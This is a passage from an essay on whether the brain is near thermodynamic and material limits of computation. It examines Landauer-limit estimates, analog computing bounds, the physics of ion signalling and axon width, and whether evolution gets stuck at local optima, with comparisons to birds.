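| 10¹⁵ synaptic events, 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ watts | 400,000 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ double-precision operations, 128 bits each | 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 watts | 8 |

The brain and its power are the same in every row, yet the result changes by a factor of several hundred million.

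The last row comes from Ma and Guo's *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). They compare the minimum of 2.37 watts with the about 3 watts they attribute to computing and communication, and conclude that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit.

Ma and Guo's operation count depends on their estimate of the brain's memory. In their model, groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of electrical activity, and the number of possible patterns depends on how finely the neurons can distinguish moments in time. For the human brain, they set this resolution to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which physicists often treat as the shortest meaningful interval. A spike lasts about a millisecond, more than 10⁴⁰ times as long. This assumption contributes to their estimate of 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. To convert memory into an operation count, they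 suppose that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds and divide by the number of bits in a double-precision operation, which uses 64-bit numbers.

Another method counts each spike as up to 10,000 operations, one for each synapse. It gives up to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but only if all 86 billion neurons fire 2,000 times a second. At the cortical average of four spikes a second, it gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. The minimum power then falls to about a thousandth of a watt, and the ratio rises from 1.26 to about 2,300. Even this estimate assumes that every synapse performs arithmetic with 64-bit numbers.

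Ma and Guo also take the closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 watts as evidence that their model is right. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out how efficient the brain is, because a count of operations chosen or accepted because it puts the brain near the limit can't also be evidence that the brain is there.

To settle how far a whole brain is from the thermodynamic minimum, we would need to know the smallest number of erasures that could produce the same behaviour at the same speed, and nobody does. Counting the events inside a brain doesn't reveal that number, because some of them may be unnecessary. The ratios for single cells and synapses are much more certain, and for the fly cells they start in the hundreds of thousands.

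### Whether the Landauer limit applies to analog computation

Every row in the table is based on the assumption that computing means erasing bits. Neurons also work with continuous quantities such as voltage, and recent theory suggests that the minimum energy for such analog computation can be even lower.

In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) studied a hypothetical machine that uses elastic parts to do the work of an artificial neural network. Each neuron's value is the position of a movable part, and springs pull that part towards a position determined by the previous layer. For any input, exactly one arrangement of the parts leaves every spring unstrained, and this arrangement is the network's answer. When the input changes, the parts move to a new arrangement.

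If the input changes slowly enough, the elastic machine can compute the new answer without dissipating any energy. This doesn't violate the Landauer limit, which applies to memories with two or more long-lived states, such as a digital bit. The machine has only one stable state for each input, so it has no old state to erase.

Working faster does take energy, because the moving parts meet friction. Tkachenko shows that the energy lost is at least proportional to

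d × kT × Γ × (τ_L/τ)

where d is the number of values in the widest layer, Γ measures how far the signal stands out from thermal noise, τ is the time allowed for the change and τ_L is a natural time scale of the machine. At the fastest speed at which the machine still works, the minimum is about kT for each value in the widest layer. The number of multiplications doesn't appear in the formula.

In a simulation of a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the energy lost at slow speeds came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. When the input changed too quickly, the parts couldn't keep up and the network's answers were no better than chance. For a large language model with 65 billion parameters, Tkachenko estimates a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each token, or fragment of text, it processes. The Landauer limit for a conventional digital version is about 10⁻⁸ joules per token,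 and current hardware uses about 1 joule.

This result undermines Cannell's claim that a precise analog multiplication must use thousands of electronvolts. Greater precision raises Γ, but taking more time can compensate for the increase. The formula shows why a thermodynamic minimum for a brain means little unless it specifies a speed.

The Landauer limit is still relevant to neurons. Levy and colleagues apply it to them because a neuron either fires or stays silent, and resets after each spike. Tkachenko's theory covers machines that settle into a low-energy state and excludes those that depend on a constant supply of energy, as spiking neurons do. It also leaves out the energy needed for control, measurement, and the physical connections between parts. The theory shows what physics might permit in an ideal device, but gives little indication of whether anyone could build one.

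Comparing it with the brain, though, makes the gap larger. Suppose such a machine had one value for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, all in a single layer, and changed them all 100 times a second. At kT per value, it would need about 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts. The brain uses about 500 million times as much.

Learning requires a minimum amount of energy however slowly the machine runs, because the machine has to change the parameters it stores. Tkachenko puts this minimum at a few kT per parameter. The brain is also far above this minimum, since Karbowski gives about 5 million kT for each bit a synapse acquires during learning.

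## What it costs to signal with ions in water

Part of the gap between neurons' energy use and the thermodynamic minimum may come from their materials, which selection has never replaced. Every known nervous system carries signals with ions in salt water, uses fatty membranes as insulation and protein channels as switches, and runs on ATP. These materials set a lower limit on a neuron's energy use, however well selection has arranged them.

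### What each material fixes

Salt water conducts electricity about 60 million times worse than copper. In a thin axon, a change in voltage fades within a fraction of a millimetre, so the axon needs sodium channels along its length to renew the spike as it travels. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals move along a computer's wires.

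The membrane is only a few nanometres thick, so it stores a lot of charge. Changing the voltage across one square micrometre of membrane by 100 millivolts, the height of a spike, takes about 6,000 sodium ions. An axon 0.3 micrometres wide has about 940 square micrometres of membrane per millimetre of length. A spike therefore lets in at least 6 million sodium ions for each millimetre it travels, and the pumps need about 2 million ATP molecules to remove them.

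Vertebrates have improved this insulation only by adding more of the same material. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many long axons, consists of layers of membrane. A hundred layers store roughly a hundredth as much charge as one, but they take up more space.

A metal core would bring a further gain. A myelinated axon might have a salt-water core 1 micrometre wide and a sheath with an outer diameter of 2 micrometres. Replacing the core with a copper wire 20 nanometres wide, and filling the remaining space with insulation, would reduce the charge the axon stores at a given voltage by a factor of six to seven. The wire's resistance would still be thousands of times lower than the salt water's. But no cell is known to grow such a wire, and copper is toxic to cells in all but small amounts.

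Protein channels determine how large a neuron's voltage changes must be. The voltage must pull on a sodium channel's charged parts strongly enough to move them despite thermal motion. One elementary charge gains 1 kT of energy by moving through 27 millivolts, so a protein with a few such charges needs a change of tens of millivolts to switch reliably. Channels also take time to change shape, which helps explain why neurons can't fire much faster than 1,000 times a second.

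Channels also make signals noisy. Neural signals depend on events in single proteins or small groups of them, such as a channel opening or a receptor binding transmitter (Schreiber, 2002). Each event uses energy and happens partly at random. A neuron can average out the randomness by using more proteins, but that uses more energy.

Each ATP molecule provides 20 to 25 kT of energy, which limits the voltages that the pumps can maintain. In a typical resting neuron, each sodium ion leaves against 66 millivolts of membrane voltage and a concentration difference equivalent to about 60 more. Each potassium ion enters against a net difference of about 24 millivolts. One cycle of the pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, which takes about 16 kT, or 64% to 80% of the energy in one ATP. The pump is therefore efficient but has little energy to spare. If the voltage and both concentration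 differences were 60% larger, one ATP could no longer drive the cycle.

Body temperature sets the level of thermal noise, and animals can do little to reduce it. A squid axon at 6°C has only about 10% less thermal energy per molecule than a human axon at 37°C.

### The least energy for sending a bit through a membrane

In *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, Bryant and Machta (2022) calculated a lower bound on the energy a cell needs to send information from one place to another. In their electrical case, the sender is an ion channel that lets in a varying current. The current spreads through the salt water and changes the charge on the membrane elsewhere. The receiver is a second channel, which detects this change on its own small patch of membrane. Thermal motion also makes the charge on that patch fluctuate, so the signal has to stand out against this noise.

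The bound depends on three quantities at each signal frequency: the energy that the sender dissipates (D), the thermal noise at the receiver (N) and the fraction of the signal's power that arrives (G). For weak signals, the energy per bit is 4π ln 2 × DN/G. Let r be the distance, σ_I and σ_O the sizes of the sender and receiver, α the conductivity of the salt water and c the capacitance of the membrane per unit area. Over short distances, the three quantities are

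D = 1 / (8π^(3/2) α σ_I)

N = 2π^(3/2) kT c² σ_O³ / α

G = c² σ_O⁴ / (α² r²)

A small sender dissipates more energy because it forces its current through a narrower space. A large receiver averages out more of the noise, and the arriving signal weakens with the square of the distance. When the three are combined, the conductivity and capacitance cancel, and the least energy per bit, in units of kT, is

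π ln 2 × r² / (σ_I σ_O)

For two 5-nanometre channels 1 micrometre apart, r²/(σ_I σ_O) is 200², or 40,000. The bound is then about 87,000 kT per bit, around 126,000 times the Landauer limit. If the sender and receiver are both ten times larger, the bound falls a hundredfold.

| Distance | Size of sender and receiver | Least energy per bit | ATP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 5 nanometres | 87,000 kT | About 4,000 |
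| 1 micrometre | 50 nanometres | 870 kT | About 40 |
| 10 micrometres | 5 nanometres | 8.7 million kT | About 400,000 |
| 10 micrometres | 50 nanometres | 87,000 kT | About 4,000 |

The formula holds only for distances well below a characteristic length, α/(ωc), where ω is 2π times the signal's frequency. Beyond that length, the energy needed rises exponentially with distance. With typical values for cells, the length is about 16 millimetres at 1,000 cycles per second, and electrical signals within most cells travel much shorter distances.

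Cells can also send signals by releasing molecules that diffuse through the water. Over short distances, the bound for this method is slightly lower, at (4 ln 2/π) × r²/(σ_I σ_O), or about 35,000 kT for the same two channels. But diffusion is slow, so at 1,000 cycles per second its characteristic length is under a tenth of a micrometre, and sending a bit 1 micrometre takes millions of times more energy than the short-distance formula gives. At this distance, diffusion is better than electrical signalling only for signals that change at most a few times a second. Bryant and Machta estimate that sound, a third option, needs about a million times as much energy as electricity when the receiver is the size of a protein. Neurons therefore seem to use a sensible method for fast signals, given the methods available to a cell.

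The calculation assumes a flat, infinite membrane, a weak signal and no noise except thermal noise. The last two are safe for a lower bound, because a stronger signal uses more energy per bit and other noise makes signalling harder. The flat membrane is a bigger problem because axons and dendrites are narrow tubes, which stop the current from spreading in every direction. The results change once the distance is greater than the tube's radius. Since many of these branches are less than a micrometre wide, even the 1-micrometre example fits a neuron's cell body better than its branches.

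The bound also doesn't cover spikes, because an axon passes its signal along a chain of channels rather than directly to the far end. A chain can use less energy than a single jump. If ten perfect relays divided 1 micrometre into equal steps, each step would need a hundredth of the energy of the single jump, and all ten would need a tenth. Real axons use far more energy than this ideal because they have to charge all the membrane along the route.

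Distance also doesn't explain why synapses use so much energy. The gap between neurons at a chemical synapse is only about 20 nanometres wide. For a sender and receiver 5 nanometres in size, the diffusion formula gives roughly 14 kT per bit, which is less than the energy from one ATP molecule. Measurements in the fly's eye imply about 10,000 ATP per bit. Most of this energy use must have another cause, such as noise, the number of molecules released or the work of recharging the receiving cell.

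A better conducting liquid would not lower the bound over short distances, because conductivity cancels out of the electrical formula. The bound is high because the current spreads out through the liquid and a tiny receiver detects very little of it. An insulated wire would guide the current to its destination. Bryant and Machta accept that there is no fundamental minimum energy for moving information, and attribute the energy requirements they calculate to life in a "watery buffer".

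### The narrowest axon that works

Salt water and protein channels also limit how thin an axon can be. Thermal motion sometimes opens sodium channels at random, even at the membrane's resting voltage. One stray opening has little effect in a thick axon. A thinner axon has fewer channels, so their random openings average out less, and each opening changes the voltage more.

*Channel noise in neurons* (White, Rubinstein and Kay) shows that the relative noise in a current falls with the square root of the number of channels that carry it. At 60 sodium channels per square micrometre, a 1-micrometre length of axon has about 190 channels if it is 1 micrometre wide, but only 19 if it is 0.1 micrometres wide. If half of the channels are open on average, the current typically varies by about 7% in the thicker axon and 23% in the thinner one.

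The same current also changes the voltage more in a thin axon, because the narrow core carries less current away. According to standard cable theory, a steady current changes the voltage about 30 times as much in an axon a tenth as wide. A channel that raises the voltage by 1 millivolt in the thick axon could therefore raise it by about 30 millivolts in the thin one, enough to start a spike if the threshold is 16 millivolts above rest.

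Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated axons between 0.025 and 3 micrometres wide. Below 0.1 micrometres, a single channel that stayed open long enough could trigger a spike, and the axon produced more than five false spikes a second, compared with about four real spikes a second in a cortical neuron. The effect remained when they doubled or halved the channel density.

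Faisal, Laughlin and John White repeated the analysis in 2005 with more accurate models of the channels. They found that false spikes begin to appear, at a rate of one every 50 seconds, in axons 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres wide, as recorded in BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. The rate rises exponentially as the axon narrows, until communication breaks down below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest axons anatomists have found are about 0.1 micrometres wide. According to *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons*, an axon's molecular machinery could fit into a narrower tube, so lack of space doesn't explain this minimum width.

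Axons slightly above the limit work, but less well than thicker ones. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated spikes travelling along an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average width of the parallel fibres in the cerebellum. The axon added about one false spike a second and rarely lost a real one. But random channel openings also sped up or slowed down the spikes, so their timing became less exact as they travelled. Each spike carried about 3.5 bits where it began and 2.6 bits after 2 millimetres. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

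Some real axons are close to the minimum width, which is good evidence that selection has pushed this part of the neuron about as far as its materials allow. Thin axons save both space and energy, so we can't tell from their width which saving mattered more. Even an axon of the minimum width uses about 650,000 ATP molecules for each millimetre a spike travels, because the spike has to charge the whole membrane.

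Cell bodies have a similar limit, because noise disrupts signalling in those less than about 3 micrometres across. According to simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, very small cell bodies may also lack room for enough mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, to power their spikes.

Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* describes axons as possibly at or close to "their physical limit". This is reasonable if it means the limit for axons with sodium channels like those in animals today. Known sodium channels differ little in how much current they let through, with conductances from 15 to 25 picosiemens (BioNumbers, *Sodium channel conductance*). Faisal and Laughlin varied this and other properties by 50% in either direction in the 2007 simulations, and noise remained a problem. If channels let through a tenth of the current,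 a much larger change, each stray opening would do less harm, but the axon would need more channels to carry a spike. A metal wire has no channels, and wires on chips work at widths of a few tens of nanometres.

### Whether other materials could do much better

Cannell doubts that changing the materials would help much, at least in an irreversible computer. In *Brain Efficiency*, he calls the brain's voltage of about 70 millivolts "minimal useful", compared with about 1 volt in ordinary chips. He calculates that at 70 millivolts, thermal noise makes a single charge switch wrongly at least 6% of the time, so a lower voltage would leave little signal. He also argues that nature's molecules, at around a nanometre, are already about as small as the parts of any electronic computer could be.

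Cannell has a good case about switches. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley found in 1952 that a squid axon's sodium conductance can rise by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. An ordinary transistor at room temperature needs about 26 millivolts to increase its current by the same factor. By this measure, protein channels are better switches than transistors, although they are much slower.

Energy use depends on how much charge moves as well as on the voltage, so a low voltage doesn't guarantee low energy use. One ion crossing 70 millivolts releases only about 2.6 kT, but a spike lets in millions of ions for every millimetre of a thin axon. It needs that many because the membrane stores so much charge, not for precision, since a spike is all-or-nothing.

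A millimetre of axon 0.3 micrometres wide has about 70 times the capacitance of the idealised chip wire that Cannell used to defend his wiring estimate. Charging the axon to 100 millivolts stores about 47 femtojoules, while charging the chip wire to 1 volt stores about 65. The energies are similar because the axon's lower voltage roughly offsets its higher capacitance. This similarity is therefore poor evidence that brains and chips are both near a limit.

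The axon doesn't need 100 millivolts to keep its signal above thermal noise either. Thermal motion makes the voltage averaged over a millimetre of this axon fluctuate by only about 20 microvolts. The spike has to be thousands of times larger mainly because the channels respond to tens of millivolts. Steven Byrnes, a winner of the contest to check Cannell's claims, argued that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance fully determine its electrical behaviour. These depend on the wire's material and shape, so no single minimum voltage applies to every irreversible device. The contest's organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become "much more skeptical".

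A computer built from small molecules can still be large. A sodium channel is a few nanometres across, but noise requires the axon around it to be at least ten times wider. Cannell himself estimates that, ignoring the machinery for maintenance and cooling, the brain's radius is probably about ten times larger than necessary, and at most a hundred times.

He also calculates that a digital computer running at the brain's voltages could switch a thousand times faster than neurons. He thinks the brain is slow because running it faster would use more power, and a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one. That may explain why a brain with a fixed power supply gains little from speed. It doesn't show that ions are as good as electrons, because a device that can run faster at the same voltage can also run slowly when energy is short.

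Despite these arguments, Cannell could still be right about what engineers can build. It might be impossible to combine better materials into a working brain-sized machine, and the switches, cooling and connections could use up most of the energy saved. DaemonicSigil grants this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, but replies that the brain would then be hard to beat because practical limits are tight, not because it is close to the thermodynamic ones.

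Evidence about whether ions are the best charge carriers has to come from physics and engineering. Evolution can't provide it, because no known animal has had metal nerves that selection could have favored over the usual kind. Hundreds of millions of years of selection would have produced well-tuned ion channels whether ions were the best possible charge carriers or merely good enough for an animal to survive. The age of the nervous system therefore supports step 5 of the energy argument, that brains are efficient by now, but it isn't evidence of how good their materials are.

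Cells had membranes, pumps and channels before there were any neurons. The membranes held cells together, and the pumps and channels controlled the salts inside them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the same materials were also nearly the best for computing, and selection for energy-efficient brains wouldn't explain it.

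## Why selection can stop at a local optimum

Cells may be a poor material for a computer, but selection could still have found the best computer that cells can make. Whether it did depends on which mutations that design requires, as well as on how strongly selection favours saving energy. Selection is strong enough to favour a single mutation that saves a lot of energy, but some better designs may need several mutations that are harmful until all of them are present.

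In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured all possible genomes as points on a map, with the height of each point showing its fitness, or how well its carriers survive and reproduce. Every peak on this fitness landscape is a local optimum. Wright wrote that selection will "easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but that innumerable other peaks will be higher. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes the passage.

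### Crossing a fitness valley

Suppose one mutation changes a neuron's sodium channels and another changes its potassium channels. Together they save energy, but either alone disrupts the timing of the neuron's spikes. The less fit intermediates form a fitness valley between the old design and the better one.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long such a pair of mutations takes to evolve in organisms that reproduce without sex. An example is a population of 10,000 organisms, each with one copy of each gene. Either mutation alone lowers reproduction by 1%. Both together raise it by 1%, about the advantage a human would get from saving 5% of the brain's energy. Each mutation arises once in 100 million births.

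The sodium mutation then appears about once every 10,000 generations. Its carriers dwindle, and on average only about 100 of them ever live before the line dies out. Each has a one in 100 million chance of gaining the potassium mutation, so about one line in a million produces an organism with both. Even then, chance eliminates the pair about 99% of the time. One line in 100 million therefore succeeds, and the wait is about a trillion generations. In general, it is roughly

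T = δ / (Nμ²s)

where N is the population size, μ is the mutation rate, δ is the disadvantage of one mutation alone and s is the advantage of the pair. The route that starts with the potassium mutation takes equally long, so having both routes halves the wait.

At ten generations a year, the 600 million years of nervous systems are only 6 billion generations, so this pair of mutations would almost certainly never have spread through the whole population. The wait is much shorter if each mutation is harmless on its own or if the population is larger.

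| Population | Wait if each mutation alone does 1% harm | Wait if each mutation alone is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 trillion generations | 100 million generations |
| 10 million | 1 billion generations | 1 million generations |

These are waits for one particular pair. If 1,000 different pairs could provide the same saving, the wait for the first of them would be 1,000 times shorter. The calculation therefore implies that some improvements are very unlikely, but it can't show that any are missing from neurons, because nobody knows how many useful pairs exist.

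A population may also reach a lower fitness peak before it crosses the valley to a higher one. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) modelled populations that could acquire either one immediately useful mutation or a more beneficial pair whose first mutation was harmful on its own. Acquiring either ruled out the other. Medium-sized populations were the most likely to acquire the single mutation, because harmful mutations spread by chance more easily in smaller populations and larger ones produced more double mutants.

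Most animals reproduce sexually, which makes valleys harder to cross. Suppose an animal carries one copy of each mutation, on different chromosomes, and mates with an animal that carries neither. Each of its offspring has a one in four chance of inheriting both. If each carrier leaves two offspring, the number of animals with both mutations falls by half every generation on average, and a 1% advantage can't make up for that loss. Mutations close together on one chromosome are usually inherited together, which avoids most of this problem.

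In *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013) propose a way for sexual populations to escape a local optimum. Some mutations have almost no effect until stress or a new environment reveals them. While hidden, they can become fairly common, which means many animals already carry the parts of a useful combination when it starts to matter. There are also many combinations, since 1,000 hidden mutations make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. In the simulations, this could make complex adaptations frequent, but the model's rates all depend on the fraction of combinations that are useful, which Trotter and colleagues treat as an unknown constant.

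An experiment with bacteria, described by Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, supports the general idea. Researchers let mutations that did not affect function build up in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, then selected for green fluorescence. Populations with these mutations evolved the new colour faster and reached higher fitness than populations without them.

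### Landscapes with many directions

Wright's map may make peaks look more isolated than they are, because a real genome can change in far more than two directions. A gene of 1,000 base pairs has 3,000 possible single mutations, and it is at a peak only if none of them helps. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of helping, about 5% of sequences would be peaks. But helpful mutations become rarer as a gene improves, so having more directions doesn't guarantee that one of them leads to higher fitness. If the chance fell to 0.001%, about 97% of sequences would be peaks.

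The best evidence comes from fitness landscapes that researchers have measured. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues edited nine base pairs in a gene that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to grow. They measured the fitness of 99.7% of the 262,144 possible versions by growing the bacteria together in a low dose of an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme the gene encodes. They sequenced the gene before and after to see which versions had become more common.

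The landscape had 514 peaks, and 408 of them were lower than the bacterium's original version. Only 74 were high, with at least 100 times the original resistance to the antibiotic. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version and moving only by mutations that became established one at a time. Still, 76.5% of the populations reached a high peak, in an average of 5.6 steps.

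Evolving populations could reach the high peaks because those peaks had very wide slopes. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares them to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. A typical high peak could be reached by uphill steps alone from 69% of all the versions, compared with 0.02% for a typical low peak. The shortest uphill path to a high peak was, on average, less than one mutation longer than it would have been on a perfectly smooth landscape, so long detours around valleys played little part.

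This is strong evidence that a landscape with many peaks need not trap most populations on poor ones. However, nearly a quarter of the simulated populations failed to reach a high peak. The map also covers only three amino acids of one bacterial enzyme, under conditions where better versions had a large advantage. Li and colleagues warn that laboratory maps leave out much of what limits evolution in nature, including how an organism develops.

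Researchers can use simulations to explore more complicated changes. In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram models organisms with simple computer programs. Each program is a rule for recolouring a row of cells step by step. The rule acts as the genome, and the resulting pattern as the organism. A rule's fitness is the number of steps before its pattern dies out, and patterns that never die out count as failures. Wolfram started with a rule whose pattern dies immediately, changed one entry of the rule at random, and kept the change if the new pattern lasted at least as long as the old one.

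In 100 runs with three colours, the lifetime often stayed the same for a long stretch and then jumped. The runs did not seem to get stuck permanently on these plateaus, and some reached rules whose patterns lasted hundreds of steps. Neutral changes allowed runs to leave the plateaus. In one long-lived rule, 8 of the 26 entries had no effect on the pattern, so 6,561 different rules produced the same pattern. A run could move among such rules until one more change would increase the lifetime. When Wolfram accepted only changes that increased the lifetime, evolution stopped after at most one step.

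An exhaustive search of the roughly 2 billion rules with two colours and a wider neighbourhood found patterns that lasted up to 308 steps. Evolution from the starting rule, changing one entry at a time, never produced a pattern that lasted more than one step. Whether evolution gets stuck therefore depends on the fitness landscape, and nobody has mapped the landscape on which neurons evolved. A simulation can also run for as long as it takes to get past a plateau, whereas animals have had a limited number of generations.

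Evolution can also make bigger jumps than a single point mutation. Brette mentions mitochondria, which biologists think descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell captured whole. More commonly, a mutation duplicates a gene. One copy can then change while the other keeps working, which might let a lineage cross a valley without losing fitness. In an experiment that Li and colleagues review, bacteria with two copies of a fluorescent protein gene accumulated more mutations than bacteria with one. But they did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, because one copy often stopped working before it became useful.

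These results make it plausible that selection has found very good versions of individual channels and pumps. Each is a protein, like the bacterial enzyme, and selection had a long time to act on small changes to it in ancient populations. The results are much weaker evidence about the layout of a whole brain, because a mutation can affect the layout only by changing how an embryo grows.

### How brains grow

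In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the sizes of brain parts in 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores such as shrews and hedgehogs. They could predict the size of most parts very accurately from the size of the whole brain. The main exception was the system for smell. They also found that the neurons of different brain parts form in much the same order in the embryos of different mammals. The parts whose neurons form last, such as the cortex, grow the most as brains get bigger, probably because the cells that produce those neurons have more time to multiply.

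Finlay and Darlington concluded that if selection favoured any one ability, the easiest response might be to enlarge almost the whole brain. This could waste energy, because a primate that needed more cortex might also have to grow and feed a larger cerebellum, even if a smaller one would have been enough.

Robert Barton and Paul Harvey challenged this view in 2000. They found that the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain, is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores, after adjusting for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that closely connected parts had changed size together, independently of changes elsewhere in the brain, a pattern biologists call mosaic evolution.

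Both findings can be right, because brain size varies so much between mammals. Suppose the size of a brain part typically varies by a factor of ten on either side of the average. Total brain size could then explain 96% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, and still leave species typically 1.6 times above or below the predicted size. If two species had the same total brain size, but one was far above the prediction and the other far below it, the part could easily differ fivefold in size between them. Development makes some proportions easier to evolve than others, but it doesn't fix them. Parts that work together may also need to grow together, and the pattern would then reflect selection more than a limit on selection.

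The size of the genome sets another limit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and can store 2 bits in each, or 6.2 billion bits. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even if each synapse had only 10,000 nearby neurons to choose from, the list would still take about 200,000 times what the genome can hold.

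Genes must therefore supply general rules for growing a brain, while experience and chance determine the details. A mutation that changes a rule may alter millions of connections at once, improving some and damaging others. Selection can't correct these connections one by one, but learning can, by strengthening useful synapses and removing others during an animal's life. Selection can perfect the brain's repeated parts more easily than its wiring, because a small genome doesn't prevent changes that help everywhere. For example, one mutation in a sodium channel gene can save energy in billions of neurons.

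It is still uncertain how rigid the rules are. Li and colleagues report that single mutations in the DNA that controls fruit fly development can greatly change where and how strongly a gene is active, and that new patterns are hard to produce with only a few mutations. They take this as a hint that the landscape of developmental networks may be highly constrained, but say more evidence is needed.

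### The laryngeal nerve and the retina

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, is often cited in arguments about whether evolution can get stuck at a local optimum. On the left side, its fibres run from the brain down into the chest, loop under the main artery leaving the heart, and climb back up the neck. In a tall giraffe, this detour adds several metres to a route that could be some tens of centimetres long.

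The detour is a historical accident. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route past the arteries that supply the gills. As the neck lengthened and the heart moved backwards in the ancestors of mammals, one of these arteries pulled the nerve along with it. Evolution could easily lengthen the nerve in small steps, but no small step can move it to the other side of the artery.

In somewhat less than 1% of people, the right nerve goes straight to the voice box because the artery it would normally loop around has developed abnormally. The abnormal artery occasionally presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult. So a mutation that shortened the nerve in this way could bring its own disadvantage, much like the single mutations in the valley example.

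Selection did fail to find a better layout for the nerve, but the detour wastes little energy. In humans it is about 20 centimetres long and adds perhaps half a gram of tissue, much of it connective. That is about 0.04% of the brain's weight, and nerves use much less energy per gram than the brain does. The wasted energy is therefore probably below the drift barrier for humans, so selection on energy might not have removed the detour even if a harmless mutation had offered a shortcut. In a giraffe, the detour also delays signals. An extra 4 metres at 50 metres per second adds 80 milliseconds, which may not matter much for a voice box.

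The retina is a weaker example of bad design. In vertebrates, the light-sensing cells are at the back of the retina, so light has to pass through several layers of neurons and blood vessels to reach them. The nerve fibres have to leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has its light-sensing cells in front and no blind spot, so the vertebrate arrangement looks like a mistake that evolution could not undo.

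The overlying tissue does less harm than this suggests. In 2007, Kristian Franze and colleagues held single Müller cells from guinea pigs between two laser beams and found that these long support cells, which span the retina, carry light with little loss, as optical fibres do. In 2014, Amichai Labin and colleagues reported that in guinea pig retinas these cells guide green and red light into the cones, which work in daylight, while more blue light leaks to the surrounding rods, which work in dim light. In the part of the human retina with the sharpest vision, the neurons that elsewhere cover the rods and cones lie off to the side.

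Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier calculated in 2009 that the inverted retina can also save space, because it lets an eye use the room between lens and retina for neurons that would otherwise need space outside. The saving is greatest in small eyes. They thought scattered light might make the octopus arrangement better in very large eyes.

Cannell cites the retina as a nearly optimal design, and the evidence supports him on how well it works. But we would also expect light-guiding cells if selection had kept improving an arrangement it could not replace. Vertebrates still have the blind spot, and no vertebrate, even among those with large eyes, is known to have reversed its retina. A lineage can therefore perform very well from an awkward starting point, but we can't tell from the retina whether a different starting point would have led to something better.

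### What birds suggest about mammals

Comparing lineages avoids part of this problem. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years with the same basic materials. If one group's neurons do the same work with less energy, the other group's neurons are not as efficient as neurons can be.

Kaya von Eugen and colleagues made such a comparison in 2022. They injected pigeons with a radioactive form of glucose that brain cells take up but can't fully break down, and followed its build-up with a PET scanner. They calculated the rate of glucose use from a model of how the tracer moves from blood to brain, then divided it by the number of neurons. In awake pigeons, the brain used about 27 micromoles of glucose per minute per 100 grams, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per minute per neuron. The rate per neuron is about a third of the average for mammals.

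Pigeon neurons use less energy than human or rat neurons, but the main reason differs between the two comparisons. A human brain uses about 31 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams per minute, hardly more than a pigeon's, but has only about 60 million neurons per gram compared with the pigeon's 150 million. A pigeon neuron therefore uses less than a human one mainly because each gram of pigeon brain contains more neurons. A rat brain has about 110 million neurons per gram and uses about 68 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams per minute, so most of the difference between rats and pigeons comes from the higher energy use of rat brain tissue.

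The evidence is also limited because the study covered one bird species, and the figures for mammals came from earlier work on a few rodents and primates. Converting the tracer signal into glucose requires a correction factor that is better known for mammals than for birds. The figure per neuron also includes the energy used by support cells. Most importantly, the researchers measured glucose use, not information processing. Small neurons with short branches and fewer synapses should use less energy, but each may also process less information.

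In a 2022 LessWrong comment, Cannell wrote that selection had probably pushed lineages to different points on a single Pareto frontier. He noted that primates, some birds and perhaps octopuses pack neurons and synapses most efficiently as brains get larger, and suggested that rodent brains were optimised for speed. On this view, the pigeon's advantage would reflect a different trade-off rather than a better design. Birds need light brains to fly, so they have small, economical neurons and give up something that mammals keep.

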